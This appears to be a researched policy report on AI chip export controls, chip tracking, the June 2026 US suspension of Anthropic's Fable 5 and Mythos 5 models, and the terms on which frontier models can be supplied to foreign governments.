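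Verification is the weak point, because outsiders have only the word of G42, and of officials who wanted the deal, that the company removed its Huawei equipment. The governments did not publish the full agreement when the companies announced it, and no independent inspection is publicly known. The promise also covered only one company. Emirati telecoms networks kept their Huawei equipment, and Huawei's role in them was among Washington's worries in the long arguments over conditions for selling the Emirates F-35 fighters, which led the Emirates to suspend the talks in 2021. The Emirates were evidently unwilling to rebuild their national phone system even to get fighter jets, but they were willing to have one company remove its Huawei equipment to get chips.

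Larger agreements followed President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The Emirates and the United States announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw up to five gigawatts of electricity. G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the compute. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips.

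Licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, with security and reporting conditions. For G42 that was about a third of the yearly figure Reuters had reported. Releasing chips in instalments gives the exporter leverage similar to what Israel gets from renewing Pegasus licences, because the buyer risks losing the next batch. But the Gulf states also had leverage, because American companies wanted their money and cheap energy, and the Gulf states escaped the caps that the Diffusion Rule would have set.

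### Checking where a chip is

Exporters usually don't know where a chip ends up after they ship it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the draft allows verification through inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips.

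To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message and times the answer. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so an answer that comes back to Singapore within five thousandths puts the chip at most 500 kilometres away, and therefore not in China. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows. Smugglers can still unplug the chip from the network, or try to extract the secret key that identifies it and answer from a machine in the right place.

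*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would come at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they have serious shortcomings that the debate has neglected. CSET recommends one central system of timed signals, run by a certified third party, with physical inspections to follow up on its findings. Location checks would also have missed the rental trade, because the rented chips were in their declared locations.

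The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the mechanisms the bill would add could expose American and allied systems to attack. Rehman's (2026) *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* argues instead that the bill is too weak. The bill's inspections are "periodic", not random, so an owner could move chips before the auditors come, and the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to impose any requirement. Rehman writes as a layperson, but the point about surprise is sound, and nuclear inspectors also rely on surprise.

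Nvidia's position has shifted, at least in private. In May 2025 its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. That December the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run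 on Nvidia's H100 chips.

Congress had not finished work on the bill by mid-November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July the Senate's managers were expected to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the related AI Overwatch Act and MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Rehman expected the final text in December. The Senate had separately passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

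### Switching chips off, and China's suspicions

Foster wants to do more than track chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described his 2025 plan to stop chips from starting up unless they have a valid export licence. He now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a chip's operating licence to be verified before the chip could connect.

Tracking is a limited form of the panopticon effect, while a licence check at start-up would create a chokepoint. The owner would become something like a renter, since the chips would stop working when the licence ended. In the example above, a cut-off would cost the owner facing a 24-month replacement time $530 million instead of $194 million, and buyers would expect this added leverage. Israel could build such limits into Pegasus because its customers had few alternatives and because a spyware buyer already accepts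 that the vendor runs the servers. A government that buys chips as national infrastructure has more reason to pay extra for ones that nobody abroad can turn off.

China has already reacted to the mere proposal of tracking features in AI chips. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it let sales resume. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. It cited the calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American experts that the technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches, and that adding them would be a gift to hackers. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

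No public evidence shows that the H20 contains any such device. The case is weaker than the one against Huawei in Lahore, where both sides agree that the Wi-Fi cards existed. Beijing also had a commercial motive to raise the suspicion, since Chinese companies that didn't buy the H20 might buy Huawei's chips instead. But the suspicion hurt sales whether or not officials believed it, and an American law requiring remote disabling would confirm it.

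### How good are the Chinese substitutes?

Huawei's Ascend chips can run AI models that have already been trained. Chinese cloud companies began using them in February 2025 to run models from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. Training a new model is harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly without failing. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

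Output was the tighter limit on Huawei's AI chip exports. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China, so other governments had little prospect of a large order. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use Huawei's AI chips, and the government disowned the announcement within about a day. The United States had just warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break its export rules, so Malaysia may have retreated as much because of American pressure as because of doubts about supply.

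The behaviour of Chinese buyers is also good evidence that they lack an adequate substitute at home. They have kept renting American chips through third countries at great expense, and Chinese universities were still buying restricted hardware in January 2026. How long this will last is uncertain. Rhodium Group's note models both weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production up to 2030, and treats that growth as the main unknown.

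### Selling widely or holding back

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that tight controls speed up its drive for self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Huang was the best-known advocate of this view. A milder version of the argument, applied to third countries, has wide support. A draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) says that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide, and the American AI Exports Program promotes sales with the same aim.

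Those who want to withhold chips from China, including the AI company Anthropic, argue that the United States has a short period in which its lead in compute matters most. They expect AI to do more and more of the work of building its successors, and they don't want China to have the compute to automate that work too.

The surveillance record offers little support for the idea that selling chips to China would bring leverage over it. An H200 in a Chinese data centre, unlike Pegasus, keeps working through any dispute. Beijing also expects a cut-off and prepares for one, much as Clayton and colleagues would predict, and by discouraging the H20 it has shown that it will turn down chips its own companies want. If the aim is dependence, renting chips to Chinese companies through American clouds makes more sense than selling to them, because that access can end overnight. Rhodium's first scenario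 assumes such a policy, but a government suspicious of the H20 would presumably also limit what its companies put on American servers.

The nearest precedent for withholding exports is Geedge's chip shortage, which seems to have delayed a new kind of surveillance without stopping the old. Rhodium's second scenario assumes strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and an end to the H200 licences. The figures below are Rhodium's estimates of the ratio, in 2030, of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies.

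| Chinese chip production | Selling and renting to China | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Grows weakly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows strongly | 3 times | 5 times |

In Rhodium's scenarios, strict controls leave the American lead in 2030 no smaller than selling would, even if the controls cause all of the strong growth in China's chip industry, as critics usually object. The lead that year is five times under both selling with weak Chinese growth and enforcement with strong growth, and enforcement gives a larger lead in 2027 (12 times, against 7). But under enforcement China would end 2030 with a much stronger chip industry, which matters for the years after. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is more likely.

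A technological lead also does not by itself give a government leverage. Once a government has refused to sell, it can threaten only further refusals, and its remaining bargaining power comes from offering to relax the restrictions. The H200 decision used up some of that bargaining power, and no Chinese concession of comparable size has become public.

For third countries, the record favours selling on conditions. G42 changed suppliers to get chips, whereas Pakistan had a rival vendor ready when Sandvine left. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a dilemma for American officials, who can restrict broadly and push buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and see more chips leak. It thinks location checks would remove the dilemma. That is too hopeful given the limits CSET found, but the checks would make generous licensing less risky. In 2025 a government that Washington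 refused could not have got many of Huawei's Ascend chips. If Chinese production grows strongly, by 2030 it probably could, and a refusal that would have hurt Malaysia or Brazil in 2025 would then mainly bring Huawei a customer.

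## What did the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models show?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut both models down for everyone that night. Service returned less than three weeks later. The order showed that Washington can cut off other governments' access to a frontier model overnight. It is poor evidence that Washington can use this power to win concessions from them. There is no public record of Washington asking them for anything, and only Anthropic made concessions.

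### From a restricted release to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their defences. Roughly 50 organisations joined the programme, Project Glasswing, and searched their own software for flaws.

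At the end of April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Trump administration officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was already using it. The second objection matters to foreign clients because they share servers with American agencies, and could lose access in a shortage even if nobody wanted to punish them.

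The objection did not last. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the project's expansion to about 150 new organisations based in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations*, the Financial Times listed France, Germany, India and Japan among the countries, and NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the new members.

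ENISA had only been offered access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The offer followed a meeting between Anthropic and the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

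On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June. The order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the two models before midnight and left its other models running. Officials issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, a flaw that Anthropic considered minor.

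| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic releases Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 200, once the new ones meet its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5), selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals | Nobody, apart from some users of the older Mythos Preview |
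| 26 June | Commerce Department exempts trusted partners | A set of American organisations (Mythos 5 only) |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls | The public from 1 July (Fable 5), American organisations first (Mythos 5) |

The partial return covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). After 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

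### The legal basis

The Commerce Department did not publish its order, so the first accounts of its legal basis were partly guesswork. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and the department has often used this power for chip exports to China.

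Reporters then obtained the letter. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that the letter relied on another power in the same act, to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds a second legal basis, a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. These accounts are consistent and describe the letter itself, so they are more reliable than the early guess about weapons of mass destruction.

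Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter required a licence for access "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Users of a hosted model never receive the model, and Commerce had long advised companies that using chips or software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department did not yet have the power to control it.

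An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation that the 2018 act requires. The government lifted the order 18 days after issuing it, so a court may never rule on these questions.

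The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips has a firmer legal basis, since it attaches its conditions to the shipment of physical chips. Still, doubts about the law made no difference to anyone using Fable 5 on 12 June, because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a company facing them will usually obey first and argue later. The order adapted export law to give the United States the power to cut other countries off from one company's models, a power that Farrell and Newman thought it lacked over the internet.

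### What Anthropic conceded

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) set out four commitments to the US government:

- Designated agencies will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about serious safeguard failures and patterns of misuse, and will show them its reports on hostile users before it publishes them.
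- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government a significant amount of compute for testing.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic also tightened Fable 5's safeguards, which made the model refuse more harmless programming requests.

The suspension order did not produce all of these commitments, which Anthropic describes as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. But an executive order of 2 June had asked developers to submit their models voluntarily for testing before release, and within a month Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had publicly promised to do so. Bove reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

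Neither side has described the commitments as a condition for lifting the order, but a bargain is likely. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and investors would worry about a company whose best products the government could switch off.

Other developers may have drawn the same lesson. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI had received no public order like Anthropic's. The executive order alone might have persuaded it to limit the release, so this is only suggestive evidence that Anthropic's experience made OpenAI more cooperative.

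In the suspension, Washington used its power over a supplier, as it did with NSO and Sandvine. There is no public record of it asking a foreign government for anything in return for restoring the models. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France a few days after the shutdown, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that they did not discuss the order. Chatham House says that a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI was discussed at the summit. Such a scheme could be used to attach conditions to access, but no conditions are public.

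Anthropic's new promise to notify American officials of significant misuse could also be the start of a panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5's customers for 30 days to detect misuse, so a foreign ministry whose staff use Fable 5 leaves a month of records with a company that shares some of its findings with another state. There is no evidence that American agencies have read a foreign government's requests, and the commitment does not extend to ordinary customer data.

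### The Pentagon's account

The order came during a long dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company refused contract terms that allowed their use for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

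In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for the government's relations with the labs. By his account, Anthropic refused in June to withdraw a model with a known flaw in its safeguards and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

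Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic before, so he was not a neutral witness. Anthropic said at the time that the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. But the two hours Michael described roughly match earlier reports of a 90-minute ultimatum, and his remarks are good evidence of how the administration views export controls. If Washington uses them to discipline American companies, as his remarks suggest, a foreign government can lose a service because of a dispute it has no part in, and could not regain it by making concessions.

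### Was it a kill switch?

Many European politicians thought the United States had just used a "kill switch", meaning the power to shut off technology that other countries depend on. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, said the order disproved the belief that Washington would never disrupt digital services to Europe. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the kill switch "no longer a hypothesis". Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5.

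*The Anthropic episode*, by the Grenoble law professor Théodore Christakis, argues that Europe was not the target of the order. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans, and seemed content when it did so. Christakis had previously criticised the order for sorting people by nationality, since it shut out a French engineer defending a hospital network but would not have stopped an American criminal.

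In his view, the order singled out foreigners because export law was the only tool available. To use emergency economic powers, the president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is meant for directing production, and no American agency can recall an AI model as regulators recall a drug. Export law can restrict foreigners' access, but it offers no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American product at home. In the 1990s, export law likewise restricted foreign sales of strong encryption while Americans used it freely.

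Christakis is probably right about the motive. But his argument depends on Americans losing the models too, so it is weaker for the weeks that followed. From 26 June, more than 100 American organisations had Mythos 5 back, while those defending hospitals and power grids in allied countries did not. The formal difference in access lasted four days, but in practice American users had priority for much longer.

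The term "kill switch" implies both that Washington can cut off access and that it intends to do so against Europe. Washington clearly has the capability, at least while the companies obey. The intent is unproven, and the evidence suggests otherwise. The motive makes little difference to a hospital that has lost its software, but it matters a great deal for leverage. A threat works by giving the target a way to avoid the harm, and in June European governments were not doing anything they could offer to stop in order to avoid it.

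### When the allies got access

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the offer 101 days earlier, on 1 June. The order was in force for only 18 of those days. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), a Dutch agency report, says that the two sides spent months negotiating how far ENISA could use the model, and that ENISA still lacked the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

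Some of that delay may have arisen because Anthropic was still clearing foreign partners with the US government after the controls ended, and some because the EU had to arrange secure access. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and by late July it was testing Mythos 5. But it did not see Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September, although comparable American organisations did. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the Financial Times, that this was the first time a major model had launched without the institute testing it first. British officials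 feared that American companies were falling into line with a protectionist administration. Anthropic did not explain its decision.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

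The British hold looks more like a possible source of leverage than the June order does. It affected one named ally, and Washington could lift it without giving up much. The institute also has no substitute, because it can learn what Mythos 5.1 can do only by testing that model. Neither government has said that Britain gave anything to end the hold.

### What Europe changed

Much of Europe's apparent response began before the order. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days earlier. Nolan reports that the package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but has no confirmed funding source. One of its proposed laws would triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years.

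The package's public procurement rules would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts, and the Commission left enforcement to member states. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble" and said that pressure from Washington had weakened it. If she is right, the United States gained more from Europe through ordinary diplomatic pressure before the shutdown than it is known to have gained from the shutdown.

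A few governments had already begun replacing American suppliers. The European Parliament had swapped Google's search engine for a French one, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public bodies off Microsoft. According to RUSI, a group of companies in Britain, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, announced around the time of the order that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. A group of that size probably began preparing before 12 June.

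The EU's powers over the most advanced models became enforceable on 2 August, on a timetable that also predated the order. The Commission can use them to demand access to a model for evaluation, but not to stop the US government from withholding one. It is hard to name a European budget, procurement rule or law that the order had produced by late 2026. Politicians argued more urgently for independence, and projects already under way may have moved faster, but independence at the frontier is expensive. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that Meta alone will invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic.

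Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without the models because of the security risks. Christakis and AI Frontiers both reply that Europe's defenders need such models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Their argument is stronger, because attackers could still get the models if Europe went without them.

### Comparison with Pegasus

The closest precedent for a state ending a hosted service is the lapse of Saudi Arabia's Pegasus licence in 2020, after which the crown prince called Israel's prime minister.

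| | Pegasus in Saudi Arabia | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time until service failed | Gradual, as maintenance lapsed | Under seven hours |
| Who lost service | One client | Every customer, apart from some Mythos Preview users |
| What restored it | A telephone call and one night's work | 18 days of talks between Anthropic and officials |
| Available substitutes | Few, some also under Israeli control | Good for most work, weaker for cyber defence |
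| When other buyers heard | More than a year later, from the press | The same night |
| What followed | Israeli airliners crossed Saudi airspace | Anthropic made commitments |

Israel's licence applied to one client, so Israel could cut off Saudi Arabia without affecting anyone else. The American order was much less precise, mostly because Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality. But *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers of Mythos Preview, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access throughout. That programme had about 200 known members. A foreign ministry with its own contract would be just as easy to identify, so Washington could target a single government much more precisely than it targeted users in June.

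Replacement time depended on the task. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it. AI Frontiers judged Europe's short-term loss to be modest, because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and European administrations had not yet built American models deeply into their work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find and reroute every internal tool that called the two models, which takes some work but not years.

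Defenders who wanted Mythos 5 had no equal substitute in June. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 12 weeks after the order and said that it had overtaken Anthropic. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before it got access to Mythos 5.

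Under the cut-off test, a customer's loss depends on which substitutes remain available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tax authority gets $2 million of value a month from Fable 5, and that moving to another American company's model takes half a month and costs $0.5 million. A cut-off would cost it $1.5 million (2 × 0.5 + 0.5). If the US government restricted every American developer at once, the authority might need six months and $5 million to adapt an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and would lose $17 million (2 × 6 + 5). Neither loss would be large enough to make a government change its foreign policy. Both would grow quickly if the whole administration came to rely on such models, or if the country was under cyberattack and needed Mythos to defend itself.

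GPT-5.5 was a good substitute only because Washington did not restrict it. OpenAI is subject to the same government, and the White House made its September request about the British institute to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Using several American developers protects a European government if Washington has a dispute with one of them, but not if Washington decides to cut off that government.

The Pegasus cut-off was also secret, so Israel's other clients could not react to it for more than a year. Every government heard about the June order within hours. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but push allies to reduce their dependence later. RUSI expects more governments to turn to open-weight models and accept being some months behind the frontier. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen,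 a Chinese model family, and Huawei markets the Chinese model DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

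## On what terms can frontier models be offered to foreign governments?

A supplier's power over a client government depends heavily on how the model is provided. An order like the one of June 2026 could not take Qwen away from Singapore, because anyone can download its weights. The best American models stay on their developers' servers, so such an order could cut off foreign access to them. In an intermediate arrangement, the government lets the supplier install and run a copy inside the country.

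### Three ways to supply a model

With hosted access, the developer can refuse any request, replace the model with a newer version and, unless it has agreed not to, read what users type. Some developers let foreign customers choose where their data are stored. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) announced an option for business customers to keep their data in Britain and an agreement for civil servants at the Ministry of Justice to use ChatGPT. Even if a customer's data stay in Britain, OpenAI could still close the account from California.

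A supplier-run copy of a model sits in a data centre in the client's country. The supplier normally encrypts the weights, and its own staff or software operate the model. The client's police can enter the building, and its courts can demand records from the operator. Seizing the machines would gain the government little because it could not read the weights without the supplier's keys. Geedge has a similar arrangement in Myanmar, where the gateways are in local data centres and engineers in China update them.

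The supplier can also hand over the weights or publish them. The files are small enough to make this practical. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which take up roughly 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight H200s (1,128 gigabytes) can hold the whole model. A ministry could start with one server, though serving an entire administration would take many more.

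Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but a client that holds the weights can train the refusals away for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. These refusals are one of the few ways a supplier can restrain a client without monitoring it, and camera systems have no equivalent.

| | Hosted access | Supplier-run copy in the client's country | Weights held by the client |
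|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off | Developer, cloud company or their home state | Supplier or its home state, and the client | Only the client |
| Who updates it | Developer | Supplier | Client, if a newer model is available |
| Who sees prompts and logs | Developer, within the limits of the contract | Depends on the contract and on who holds the keys | Only the client |
| Who can stop misuse | Developer | Supplier, if it can see the logs | Nobody outside the client state |
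| Time to replace it after a cut-off | Weeks if a rival will serve the client, otherwise many months | A few months if the client owns the chips | None, though the model falls behind |

American law on exporting model weights is unsettled. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some weights, but the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026. A lab would still be unwise to assume it could give a foreign government its best weights. The Commerce Department restricted hosted access by letter in June, and it has a much stronger legal case for restricting a file that leaves the country.

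### A health ministry's choice

Suppose a health ministry wants a frontier model to help doctors write up their notes, and is planning for five years. In this invented example, the best model is worth $3 million a month to the ministry after fees.

If the ministry uses hosted access and the developer cuts off its access, moving to a rival takes a month and costs $1 million, so the ministry loses $4 million (3 × 1 + 1). If the developer's home state orders every company under its authority to stop serving the ministry, the ministry has to buy chips and adapt an open-weight model. That takes nine months and costs $20 million, so the ministry loses $47 million (3 × 9 + 20).

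The ministry could instead spend $14 million on its own chips and have the supplier run a copy of the model on them. Changing companies would then take longer, because the rival would have to install its model locally. The ministry would lose $9 million (3 × 2 + 3). A state-ordered cut-off would cost it $18 million (3 × 4 + 6), since it would already have the chips.

The ministry could also stay with hosted access and prepare a backup. For $12 million over the five years, its engineers could adapt an open-weight model, test it regularly and keep it ready on chips rented from a domestic company. After a state-ordered cut-off they would need a month and $2 million to switch, so the ministry would lose $5 million (3 × 1 + 2).

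Finally, the ministry could run the open-weight model from the start. Setup costs $20 million, and if the weaker model is worth $0.4 million a month less, the ministry also loses $24 million in value over five years.

| Arrangement | Certain extra cost | Loss if one company refuses | Loss if the home state cuts it off | The same, with three months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | None | $4m | $47m | $38m |
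| Supplier-run copy on the ministry's chips | $14m | $9m | $18m | $9m |
| Hosted access with a tested backup | $12m | $4m | $5m | $2m |
| Open weights from the start | $44m | None | None | None |

Suppose the home state threatens to cut off access unless the ministry's government drops a tax on foreign technology companies that raises $30 million. The threat can work only if the ministry relies on plain hosted access. Three months' notice would not change that, because most of the ministry's loss comes from having to start without chips or a tested alternative.

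With these numbers, the backup protects the ministry better than the supplier-run copy and costs slightly less. The copy's advantage is that patients' notes stay in the country. But if nobody has tested the backup for two years and it needs six months and $10 million of repairs, the loss is $28 million, more than with the supplier-run copy.

The ministry's calculation also excludes the rest of the government. If ten ministries of this size relied on the same hosted model, a state-ordered cut-off would cost them between $290 million and $470 million, depending on how much of the replacement they could share. Plain hosted access might be a sensible choice for each ministry, but if all ten chose it, a foreign state would have considerable leverage. A finance ministry or digital agency would do well to pay for one backup that all of them can use.

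### What the American labs offer

OpenAI announced its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) said it would help partner governments build data centres at home, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and set up a start-up fund with them. The partners would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project in the United States. The company wanted ten projects in the first phase.

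The data centres are supposed to support a country's data sovereignty, but OpenAI keeps control of the models. In a security paper for the programme, OpenAI promised that nobody would get access to its systems or models without its "direct approval". It said it would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it and warned that some advanced models might not suit certain environments. It was also consulting the American officials who oversee export controls. A partner government may therefore have a data centre on its own soil and still depend on OpenAI, and in effect on the American government, to decide which models run in it.

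Neither the launch announcement nor the security paper states on what grounds OpenAI could withdraw a model from a partner, or how much warning it would give. Individual contracts may include these terms. Governments that sign them have good reason to publish those clauses, since their parliaments will want to know.

Other agreements commit the two sides to much less. OpenAI signed a memorandum with Chile's science ministry on 17 November 2026 to train civil servants and help start-ups build applications. It is non-binding and sets no investment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore in October on AI safety and model evaluation, which also gives no figures (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Such memoranda give a government no right to continued service,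 and they give the supplier little leverage until civil servants have built their work around the product.

### Washington's menu

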